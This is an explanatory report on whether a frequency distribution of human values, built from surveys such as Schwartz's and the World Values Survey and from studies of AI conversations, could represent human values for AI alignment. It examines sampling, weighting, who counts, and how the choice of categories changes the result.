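# Could a Frequency Distribution of Human Values Represent Human Values for an AI?

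## What would it mean to represent human values as a frequency distribution?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend, prefer or value. It involves both the technical problem of training a system to pursue a given aim reliably and the question of what that aim should be. People disagree about what matters, so a developer who wants to build an AI with "human values" has to decide which values those are, and whose. One simple answer is to measure them by asking many people what they value, counting how common each answer is, and giving the AI the resulting frequency distribution.

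*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most never define "value." In this report, a value is something a person treats as important in judging what to do or want, such as freedom or loyalty. Counting values requires first sorting them into categories, called value types. A value distribution records how many people in a population hold each value type, or how many hold it to each degree.

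### A toy plot

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people to name the one thing that matters most to them, and sorts the answers into four value types.

| Value type | People who name it |
|---|---|
| Care | 34 |
| Freedom | 26 |
| Fairness | 22 |
| Loyalty | 18 |

A bar chart of these four counts is about the simplest form a frequency distribution of values can take. Its mode, the most frequent value type, is care. A mode need not be a majority, and here 66 of the 100 people named something other than care.

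This plot has no median or mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Care, freedom, fairness and loyalty have no natural order and can't be added up. To get either average, the researcher has to ask a different kind of question, such as how much freedom matters to each person on a scale from 0 to 10. If five people answer 2, 3, 3, 9 and 10, the mode and median are both 3, and the mean is 5.4, an answer none of them gave.

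Plots much like the toy one exist. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude then assigned each person's main hope for AI to a single category. The most common was "professional excellence" at 18.8%, followed by "personal transformation" at 13.7% and "life management" at 13.5%. These are hopes for a technology, held by people who already use it, so they are not a distribution of human values in general. But the form is the same, with one answer per person and a mode far below half. The interviews also suggest that the distribution depends on when the questioning stops. Many people began by talking about productivity and brought up things like time with their families only when the interviewer asked what productivity would do for them. A survey that recorded only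 first answers would presumably have shown a taller bar for work.

### Three roles for the plot

Whether a plot like this could "represent" human values depends on what it is used for. It could describe people, serve as the AI's alignment target (whatever developers train or instruct the AI to act in accordance with), or be one input among others. Each use has a different standard of success, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

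A description only has to be accurate. The 100 people must resemble the population they stand for, the same question must get roughly the same answers when asked again, and the people in one bar of the chart must really have something in common. The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that even truthfulness, which most people seem to value, covers essential differences in what they want from an AI. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) shows how one word can cover several values. Among people who value "honesty", one attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether their own words feel true to them.

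A more detailed description might avoid some of this. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) argues that a single value system can misrepresent the diversity within a society, and proposes describing the society by clusters of people with similar value preferences. But even a detailed description doesn't determine what an AI should do. If 18 people in 100 put loyalty first, that doesn't establish whether loyalty deserves any weight in a decision.

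An alignment target has to guide action. Klingefjord and colleagues define the term more narrowly than above, as a data structure that one can turn into an objective function, which is a score the model is trained to raise. The toy plot is not yet a target by that definition, because it contains four numbers and no way to score anything an AI might do. For example, if a student asks whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, fairness favors reporting the friend and loyalty favors keeping quiet. The counts of 22 and 18 don't determine how the AI should answer without a rule for using them.

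Klingefjord and colleagues list six properties of a good target. It should be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour in particular situations, carry over to new situations, and yield wiser values as more people contribute. It should also resist manipulation, have the endorsement of the people it affects, and be open to inspection. The toy plot does very well on inspection, since anyone can read the four counts, and may do fairly well on endorsement, since each respondent counts once. It does badly on guidance, because "care" gives a model almost no help in answering a parent whose children keep disobeying. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't make the values wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues reject popular and average values largely for this last reason, saying they represent "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Someone who favours plain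 counting could reply that this criterion assumes what is in dispute, namely that some people's values are wiser than others'.

Researchers have already tried targets built from public input. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers trained a language model on those with broad support. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the statements people agreed on included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", which are hard to read as values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes another kind of target, a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against aligning AI to aggregated preferences because the values people hold have also produced failed states and extreme inequality. Even if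 that argument is right, the plot can still describe people's values, and an accurate plot has to include any cruel ones.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is an example of using a frequency distribution as one input among others. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Its reviewers also considered risks that participants could not have seen from a single prompt, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation.

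Success is harder to define in this role than in the other two. At a minimum, what people say must be able to change the outcome, and the designers must be able to explain when and why they overrule it. OpenAI's exercise meets the first requirement. It is less clear whether it meets the second, because the company's internal review decided which disagreements mattered.

### Why the idea appeals

Much of the appeal of a frequency distribution is that it avoids having a small group of developers pick the values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that letting developers choose would be a problem even if they had found the true moral theory. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and evidence and argument would probably not persuade them all, so an AI built on one doctrine would impose it on everyone else. Gabriel adds that in practice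 an AI can only align with some set of beliefs about value, never with value itself. If so, a survey can at least measure the right kind of thing, which is people's beliefs.

Members of the public seem to partly share the worry about developers. *Aligned with who?* summarises a survey that asked 1,000 people in the United States which instructions very capable AI should follow. "Whatever the company who made the AI wants" ranked last. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer ranked near the top, but below having the AI do what it believes is best for society, which does not require it to count anybody's values.

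In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) gives a more strategic reason for sharing control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) A person who tries to align AGI to their own values may lack the power to do it, would coerce others if they succeeded, and invites everyone else to race to do the same. John would rather align it to a process that responds to every person's values, including how strongly they hold them. The toy plot falls short of this because it gives each of the 18 people who chose loyalty the same weight, whether loyalty is a mild preference or the centre of their life.

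The plot also shows disagreement, for example as bars of 34, 26, 22 and 18, which the usual training methods hide. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a single score to their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats conflicting judgements as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really disagree, the method amounts to a voting rule that nobody openly chose. Other people can also check the plot by drawing a new sample and seeing whether the bars come out at similar heights. Some of the studies covered in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cannot be checked in a comparable way, because they set their criteria for alignment without any human input.

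### Social choice ethics

The proposal has no single author and turns up in online discussions, usually as a reply to the complaint that "human values" is not one thing. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argued along these lines that if humans are not aligned with each other, it will be very hard to align an AI with humans in general. A commenter on the post suggested starting from "the broad swath of human values", as the designers and a random sample of online workers would define it, and then updating that definition by observing people.

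The nearest academic equivalent is "social choice ethics". Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term for the view that the right ethical framework for an AI is the one that matches society's aggregate ethical views. Social choice is the study of how to turn individual views into group decisions, and voting is the standard example. Baum finds the same structure in two older proposals. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they could think as well as it does, and act on the combined result. The other is "bottom-up" ethics, in which an AI learns right and wrong from the people around it, somewhat as a child does. Like a frequency distribution, both proposals take the AI's values from many people at once, so Baum's criticism of them applies to the distribution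 as well.

According to the procedural justification for social choice ethics, people should have a say in decisions that affect them. In Yudkowsky's words, which Baum quotes, an AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The abstention justification is less high-minded: developers who would rather not wrestle with ethics can pass the question to society. (Baum also mentions the hope that crowds judge better than individuals, but sets it aside because "better" needs a standard from outside the crowd.)

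Both justifications assume that society has a single aggregate view for the AI to find. Baum argues that there are many, and that which one the AI finds depends on decisions designers must make beforehand about whose views count (standing), how to measure them and how to combine them.

Standing concerns whose values count. In the toy example, whoever picked the 100 people left out everyone else, including future generations and animals.

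Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each individual values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy, and either method could arguably capture her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the estimated rates ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that the future matters more than the present, and an infinite rate means that it does not matter at all. Much of the spread appears to come from differences in the studies' methods. Measuring idealised values, the ones people would hold after more reflection, does not avoid the problem, because someone must still decide how long people should reflect and whether they should do so alone or in a group.

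Aggregation combines many views into one. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A plain head count would never allow that. Baum gives a cautionary example in Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from every exchange with Twitter users. People who wrote to it often had more influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have produced a better-behaved chatbot from the same users.

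Baum argues that even if the designers left these decisions to the AI or to the public, the process for settling them would need a starting arrangement. For example, a vote on who may vote needs an existing electorate. Women in the United States gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum seems right to conclude that the abstention justification fails. A developer who uses the plot has made ethical decisions, whether or not they noticed. The procedural justification still holds in a weaker form, since Baum allows that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views. The important question is how much it does so, which Baum does not measure. One rough test would be to vary the sample, the wording and the rule, and see whether the result changes. If care came out on top every time, the designers' choices would have imposed little. The toy plot's result looks less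 stable than that, because five people switching from care to freedom would change the mode, and a slightly different question might move five people.

The argument also matters more for some of the three roles than for others. A bar chart can look neutral because it stops before aggregation, but someone has already decided whose values to include and how to measure them. That may be good enough for a description, because the researcher can state both choices beside the chart. A target also requires a decision about how to aggregate the values. When the plot is one input, someone still has to aggregate them, though a committee may do so by judgement instead of by formula. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on Baum to make the same point, that the designer's choice of an aggregation rule is a moral one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also denies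 that human values define a unique target, and adds that the target may change over time, which would make even a well-made plot out of date.

None of this shows that designers would do better to choose an ethical theory themselves. A designer who programs an AI to maximise welfare must also decide whether to count the welfare of future generations. Baum thinks such decisions can matter more than whether the AI uses social choice or a fixed theory. For example, a self-driving car that counts future generations may well drive to save energy under either approach.

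## Whose values have been measured, and what was found?

In 1921 the German philosopher Eduard Spranger divided people into six types: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, 2018) explains that Spranger thought one of these orientations predominates in each person. If Spranger was right, a plot that gives each person one value, like the toy plot of 100 people, leaves out very little. Most later researchers have not relied on his assumption and instead ask each person about many values. Their findings depend quite a lot on how they ask.

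### Ranking and rating

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose main book on human values appeared in 1973, asked people to rank two lists of 18 values in order of importance. One list contained goals in life, such as freedom, and the other contained ways of behaving, such as honesty. Ranking forced people to make trade-offs because they couldn't put everything first. For a whole population, the results show how many people put freedom first, how many put it second, and so on for each value. These counts don't measure how strongly people hold their values, since someone who slightly prefers freedom to equality can give the same ranking as someone who would die for freedom.

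Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had people rate values instead. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) describes the procedure. Respondents read 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, and rated how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The researchers then averaged the ratings within ten value types, which Schwartz had derived from a theory of what human life requires. The benevolence score, for example, is the average rating of helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible.

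Schwartz and Bardi accept that rating abstract nouns on a nine-point scale does not suit everyone. A later questionnaire by Schwartz uses portraits instead. Respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how similar each person is to themselves. One portrait for achievement describes someone who wants to show their abilities and be admired for them. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the 21-portrait version, which offers six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of residents across Europe, includes these portraits. The questionnaire is inexpensive and easy to answer, but a respondent's score for each value type is the mean of only two answers, or three for universalism.

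### An order that recurs

Schwartz and Bardi compared ratings from 63 nations, gathered between 1988 and 1998. They used three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54. The table gives the average ratings, which they adjusted so that each sample's overall average is about 4.

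| Value type | What it covers | 13 nations | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one knows well | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
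| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Religious and cultural customs | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence comes first and power last in all three columns. Most individual nations have a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages of all the others (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The typical correlation was about .9 in each set, and 83% of samples had a correlation of at least .80.

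This is probably the best evidence that "human values" refers to something fairly stable across cultures. But the ten averages can correlate highly even when groups disagree about which values matter most. Power averages more than two points below benevolence, while the top four value types in the 13 nations are within 0.34 points of each other. Much of the agreement could therefore come from nearly everyone ranking power, tradition and stimulation low. Teachers in Singapore ranked security first, and students in the United States ranked achievement and hedonism second and third. Knowing that both groups care less about power would do little to help an AI weigh security against self-direction.

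The black African teacher and student samples are also an exception. All of them put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did the student samples from Fiji and the Philippines. Some of these respondents may have struggled with the questionnaire, since the answers in six samples, including ones from Uganda and Nigeria, did not properly separate several of the value types. But bad data is probably not the full explanation, because the African samples agree closely with each other (average correlations of .92 for teachers and .94 for students). These samples seem to reflect a different order of priorities. This pattern could not have appeared in the 13-nation set, because its only African sample consisted of employed White residents of one South African town.

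The ranking of values seems fairly stable across different choices of items. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value type into two halves, scored the halves as if they were separate questionnaires, and repeated this 20 times. The rankings from the two halves correlated at .84 on average. In three quarters of the splits, benevolence and power moved by at most one rank, while universalism and security could move by two. However, every half came from the same theory and used the same kind of question, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if people were asked about their values in a very different way.

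### When each person gets one value

In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte and colleagues (2020) point out that averages like these are not frequencies, and that the average person in a divided country may not resemble anyone who lives there. They count people instead, using 92,415 responses to the European Social Survey's 2012 and 2014 rounds in 30 countries. The result is close to a real version of the toy plot.

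Witte and colleagues' method uses Schwartz's finding that the ten value types form a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who most values stimulation, for example, should rank hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. They wrote down an ideal ranking for each value type and correlated every respondent's ten scores with each ranking. They assigned respondents to the type with the highest correlation if it was above .50, and put everyone else in an eleventh class, "non-classified".

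About 30% of respondents were in that class, the largest in both rounds. Its share ranged from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) gives a higher figure. It cites Witte and colleagues for the claim that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and then uses 53% as the share for human populations in general. The 53.0% is the figure for Hungary in 2014. "No single dominant value" is also a loose description of what Witte and colleagues measured, because their test concerns a person's whole ranking of values. Someone who puts stimulation first and tradition second has a clear favourite but can fail the test, because the theory treats those two values as opposites. Witte and colleagues suggest that many people who fail the test may combine values that the theory expects to conflict, such as universalism and power.

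Even if only 30% of people are non-classified, anyone plotting one value per person has to decide how to handle them. Yehudai and colleagues faced this choice when simulating populations with language models. They tried dropping the non-classified people, spreading them evenly over the ten value types, and representing them with a model that had no assigned value. The Hungarian figures show how much the choice matters.

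| Hungary, 2014 | Kept as a separate class | Dropped | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 10.4% | 22.1% | 15.7% |
| Tradition | 6.7% | 14.3% | 12.0% |
| Power | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Non-classified | 53.0% | – | – |

Benevolence is the most common value type in every column, but its share more than doubles when the analyst drops the non-classified people. Spreading them evenly across the value types multiplies the share for power by more than eight, even though these people gave no sign of wanting power. Keeping them as a separate class is the most accurate description, but it is awkward for an alignment target because the tallest bar would then give the AI no instruction.

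Counting also makes countries look less alike than averaging does. Universalism was the best match for 32.0% of people in Finland and 2.0% in Lithuania. Conformity was the most common value type in Bulgaria, at 22.5%, but was below 5% in Denmark. These differences are all within Europe and Israel, which cover a small part of the range of human cultures. They do not contradict Schwartz and Bardi, who used another questionnaire and compared averages, but someone who had read only their study would probably expect Finland and Lithuania to have much more similar plots.

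### Opinions in 92 countries

The World Values Survey has much wider coverage. It has covered 90 countries with more than 90% of the world's population since 1981, according to the University of Michigan's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*. Its interviewers mostly ask for opinions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life or whether men make better political leaders than women. The result for each question is a simple distribution of answers.

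The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey is the seventh, which closed with a final update in April 2024. The European Values Study, a sister project, reports that the two projects' joint dataset contains 102 surveys from 2017 to 2022, with more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions. Fieldwork for the eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*, and the two projects planned the European part for 2026 and 2027.

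Researchers usually summarise country differences on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation). doc.surf's *World Values Survey* groups countries on these scales but does not identify the survey wave. Most of Latin America scores high on traditional and self-expression values. Russia, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Estonia combine secular-rational values with survival values, while Japan, Germany, France and the Nordic countries score high on secular-rational and self-expression values. Many African and Muslim-majority countries combine traditional and survival values.

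Opinion items mix values with beliefs, which makes it harder to extract values from them. doc.surf reports that a majority of the world's population still thinks men make better political leaders than women. Some of those people may value male authority, while others may hold a false belief about ability and would change their answer if they saw good evidence. An AI that received only the distribution could not separate the two groups, though it would have good reason to treat them differently.

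### Values in conversations with an AI

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in ordinary conversations instead of using a questionnaire. They started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply required judgement and not just facts. Claude models then listed the values the assistant showed and those the user stated. Human reviewers who checked the method judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. The study found 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 distinct human values.

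| Human value | Share of conversations | AI value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The human distribution is very flat, with the most common value at under 4% and a long tail. Part of the contrast with the AI column comes from the method. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded only the human values that users explicitly stated, but for Claude they also counted values its replies implied. They found no stated human value in 54.9% of the conversations.

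Presenting this list as the values of humanity would be strange. "Authenticity" came up most often when people wanted help with marketing copy, fiction or career materials, so it frequently described how a text should sound. Clarity and efficiency are also standards for a piece of work. Nothing in the human top ten resembles benevolence, which ranks first in the questionnaires. The most likely reason is that people rarely mention their families' welfare when they ask for help with a task such as shortening a cover letter.

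The Claude conversations are a worse sample of humanity than any of the surveys. They cover one week of one company's users, and each conversation is counted separately, so a person who used Claude fifty times could count fifty times. Huang and colleagues also removed values that appeared in only one or a few conversations, and reduced everything to short English labels. They set out mainly to learn which values Claude expresses, and the sample is good for that purpose. It can also contain values that no questionnaire designer thought to include. For example, Huang and colleagues note that few of the frameworks they looked at have anything like "logical coherence".

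### Stated values and conduct

All of these methods depend on what people say, except for the half of Huang and colleagues' study that concerns Claude. People can easily say that honesty matters, so their answers might not reflect their real priorities. Schwartz and Bardi address this worry by citing studies from about 20 countries and territories in which value ratings predicted behaviour, including voting, consumer purchases, choice of medical specialty and cooperation in experiments. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to make a good impression do not systematically rate values as more important. They conclude that the ratings do reflect real priorities.

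The studies are good evidence about who values benevolence more than whom, but weaker evidence that benevolence outranks power in most people's lives. If people who rate benevolence higher also help others more, then the ratings capture differences between people. That correlation would be the same if everyone overstated their benevolence by a full point, but the overstatement would raise benevolence's average rating and could place it above power.

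It is also hard to measure values by watching what people do, because most actions bear on several values at once (European Social Survey, 2023). Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation, so an observer cannot tell which value to record. Baum's example of the fast-driving environmentalist shows the same person giving two answers. Baum considers letting designers use whichever method gives the result they think better, and compares this to a "nudge", such as making organ donation the default. That would leave the ethical decision with the designers again.

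People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana rates freedom 6 and loyalty 5, and Ben rates them 4 and 3. Ana may care more about both, or she may just tend to give high marks. The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating, which gives both Ana and Ben +0.5 for freedom and −0.5 for loyalty. Witte and colleagues apply this correction, though they acknowledge critics who have shown that a person's average rating carries real information. They argue that what matters is how people trade values off against each other. That seems right for choosing between freedom and loyalty. But a corrected plot can't show that one person cares about everything more than another does, which would matter to anyone who wants to give strong preferences more weight than weak ones.

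### Who is missing

Large samples can still leave people out. Among the 13 national samples in Schwartz and Bardi, the Chinese sample covers only Shanghai factory workers, the Dutch sample only employed men, and the Russian sample only Muscovites. None of the 13 comes from North America. Samples of teachers and students cover many more countries, but both groups have more schooling than most people.

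The World Values Survey does better, since its teams try to sample whole adult populations, but their methods vary. IHSN, an international network that catalogues household surveys, reproduces the rules for the earlier waves. These allowed either probability samples, in which people who refused could not be replaced, or quota samples, in which interviewers looked for people who fit set categories. The rules also describe non-response as a growing concern. People who refuse interviews may well have different values from people who accept them, which is hard to check without their answers.

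The joint dataset averages about 1,500 respondents per survey, so without further weighting a small country counts about as much as India. Schwartz and Bardi gave every nation equal weight. As a check, they gave equal weight to eight world regions instead, and the order of value types stayed exactly the same for both teachers and students. They mention weighting by population but prefer equal weights because cross-national studies usually compare groups rather than individuals.

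The choice can matter much more for frequencies. The table combines Witte and colleagues' 2012 results for Sweden, Iceland and Russia, chosen here for their contrast. The countries' populations were then about 9.5 million, 0.3 million and 143 million.

| Best-matching value type | Each country counts equally | Each person counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 20.3% | 5.2% |
| Benevolence | 18.0% | 13.4% |
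| Conformity | 6.0% | 11.4% |

Both columns come from the same interviews. When each country counts equally, universalism is the most common value type, more than three times as common as conformity. When each person counts equally, universalism is less common than both of the other types.

Weighting by person fits the procedural argument for consulting people, which is that each of them will have to live with the AI. Baum notes that a strict rule of one individual, one vote can let a majority override a minority's interests. The United States gives every state two senators to protect small states from this. But when people are grouped, the result depends on where someone draws the boundaries, as it does with electoral districts. For a description, weighting by person seems the sensible default, with the national figures alongside. A target that affects small cultures may need to protect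 them, but it would be clearer to do that with an explicit rule than through the weights.

### Who should count

Better sampling cannot settle who should be in the population. Baum observes that about a quarter of living humans are under 15, and that elections and most surveys leave them out. The reason given is that children lack the capacity for considered judgements, which is more plausible for toddlers than for fourteen-year-olds. Leaving them out also shifts the results, because younger people tend to hold different views, for example on gay and transgender people. Baum thinks the harm may be limited as long as parents are counted, since parents care about how their children fare.

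Future people have no such advocates. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and Baum argues that an AI that initially counts only the present generation will probably give them little consideration. Nobody can survey them, so the designer would have to choose someone to answer for them. Because there could be so many future people, that choice could outweigh everything else in the distribution. Baum raises a similar problem about AI systems, since anyone who can copy them could outvote humanity if they ever merit standing.

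Baum gives the example of a livestock farm run by robots. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue any existing cruelty, or make it worse if the managers have less sympathy for the animals than the farmhands did. Researchers can observe a cow's behaviour and scan its brain, but they would still have to guess what it values.

A cow or a newborn baby has an interest in not suffering, whether or not it has values. A distribution of values can include such interests only indirectly, through the values of people who care about others. Universalism, as Schwartz and Bardi define it, covers the welfare of all people and of nature, and it ranked second or third in each of their sets. That gives animals and future people some weight in the distribution, but the amount depends entirely on how much current adults care about them. Anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters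 regardless of public opinion needs to account for it in another way, for example as a constraint on what the AI may do.

Baum also asks about "the Hitlers and bin Ladens", along with serial killers and rapists. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals, and a designer could exclude some people in a similar way. But someone would then have to define who is unfit, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed a great deal over time. One way to reduce this problem is to exclude values instead of people. A murderer's wish for decent medical care could then count like anyone else's, but nobody's wish that others suffer would be given any weight. The designer would still have to judge which values to exclude.

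This decision is already partly built into existing questionnaires. Schwartz and Bardi define values as desirable goals, and none of their ten types is cruelty, though power is the nearest. A sadist who answered honestly would have no way to report valuing cruelty, except perhaps by marking "helpful" as opposed to their principles. A low count of cruel values in such a survey is therefore almost no evidence of how common they are. Huang and colleagues looked at conversations instead, and found that Claude strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of them. The values most associated with this resistance included "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

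### With which humans?

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who wrote *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, thinks people will be surprised by "how little consensus there actually is" about what a good AI would value. He can be right despite the apparent conflict with the order that Schwartz and Bardi found, because benevolence means concern for the people one is close to. Two families in a land dispute can both put benevolence first on the questionnaire and still be in conflict, since each is benevolent towards its own members.

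Someone replied to Miller that some questions are easy, since nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller agreed that very few people want that, but answered that some groups, including anti-natalists (who think it is wrong to have children) and eco-extremists, advocate human extinction. Frequencies are useful here because, unlike a list of the views that exist, they distinguish a view that very few people hold from one that splits a country in half. Miller also grants that some judgements are close to universal, such as that murder is worse than assault and assault worse than theft.

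Miller's examples involve fewer people and are harder to deal with. In one, a domestic robot serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. In another, an AI advises an army platoon whose decisions affect its own soldiers, a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians. Miller asks whether such a system should answer to whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, or whoever it affects most. Each choice gives a different population, with its own distribution of values. In the household, the toddler and the grandparent might be unable to complete a questionnaire, and a survey of 92 countries contains almost nothing about what the other three want.

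## How are the axes chosen, and how much depends on them?

The distributions in the previous section all depend on categories that researchers chose before counting. In the toy plot, care is the most common value type because 34 of the 100 people named it. Suppose 19 of them meant care for their families and 15 meant care for strangers. A researcher who treated these as separate types would replace the single bar with two shorter ones.

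| Value type | One bar for care | Two bars for care |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 34 | – |
| Care for family | – | 19 |
| Care for strangers | – | 15 |
| Freedom | 26 | 26 |
| Fairness | 22 | 22 |
| Loyalty | 18 | 18 |

Freedom is now the most common value, although nobody has changed their mind. If the researcher then divides freedom evenly into freedom of thought and freedom of action, fairness becomes the most common, with 22 answers. An AI that acted on the most common value would have a different priority under each of these three groupings of the same 100 answers.

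Schwartz's value types include a real example of the first split, between benevolence and the part of universalism that concerns people in general. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) write in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that the two "differ only in the object of concern". A researcher who thought that difference was unimportant could merge them into one type called care.

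Dividing a value type more finely puts it at a disadvantage when values are counted, but gives it more chances to come first when ratings are averaged. Benevolence had the highest average in the 13 national samples. If a researcher split its items into two groups, at least one group would average as much or more, so some form of benevolence would stay ahead of the other types. But universalism was not far behind, and one of its parts could take first place if the researcher split it and people rated that part highly enough.

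### Where value types come from

Schwartz derived his ten value types from three things that human life requires: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. But in 1992 he called his division of the space "arbitrary", because the values form a continuum. Later work compared this continuum to the circle of colours, which people can divide into few or many named colours without being wrong.

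The 2012 revision divided the same circle into 19 values, using theory and data, with some judgement where these didn't settle the matter. Schwartz and colleagues first asked whether the definition of each type had several components. They then checked maps of 344 samples from 83 countries, which place items close together if people rate them similarly, and looked at earlier statistical tests of the same questionnaires. Self-direction split clearly into thought and action. The definition of stimulation had three components (excitement, novelty and challenge), but its items stayed together on the maps, so it remained one value. Some of the tradition items concerned humility, which the definition of tradition didn't mention, and humility became a separate value. The evidence for dependability was thinner, and the team kept it mainly because it seemed conceptually different from caring.

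Finer categories can reveal differences that broad ones hide. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that divided security into concern for one's own safety and concern for the stability of society. Concern for society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all. A plot with a single bar for security could not show this difference. Schwartz and colleagues don't claim that 19 is the correct number of values, however. Researchers can merge neighbouring values into ten, four or two, depending on what they want to study.

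Moral foundations theory starts from moral judgements instead of goals in life. It originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that progressives prioritise care and especially equality, while people on both sides of politics value proportionality. A single bar for fairness would therefore combine a value that divides left and right with one they largely share.

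Another theory, morality as cooperation, treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of living together. Its main proponent, Oliver Scott Curry, lists seven such rules: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. On this list, the 19 people in the toy plot who care for their families would have their own value type, but the 15 who care for strangers would have no obvious place.

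Researchers can also let software form the categories. Huang and colleagues converted each of the 3,307 values that Claude expressed into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then used k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. This gave 266 groups, which they combined into 26 and then into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. People edited the group names. The grouping didn't use a theory of values, but the researchers still had to choose how to measure similarity and how many groups to make.

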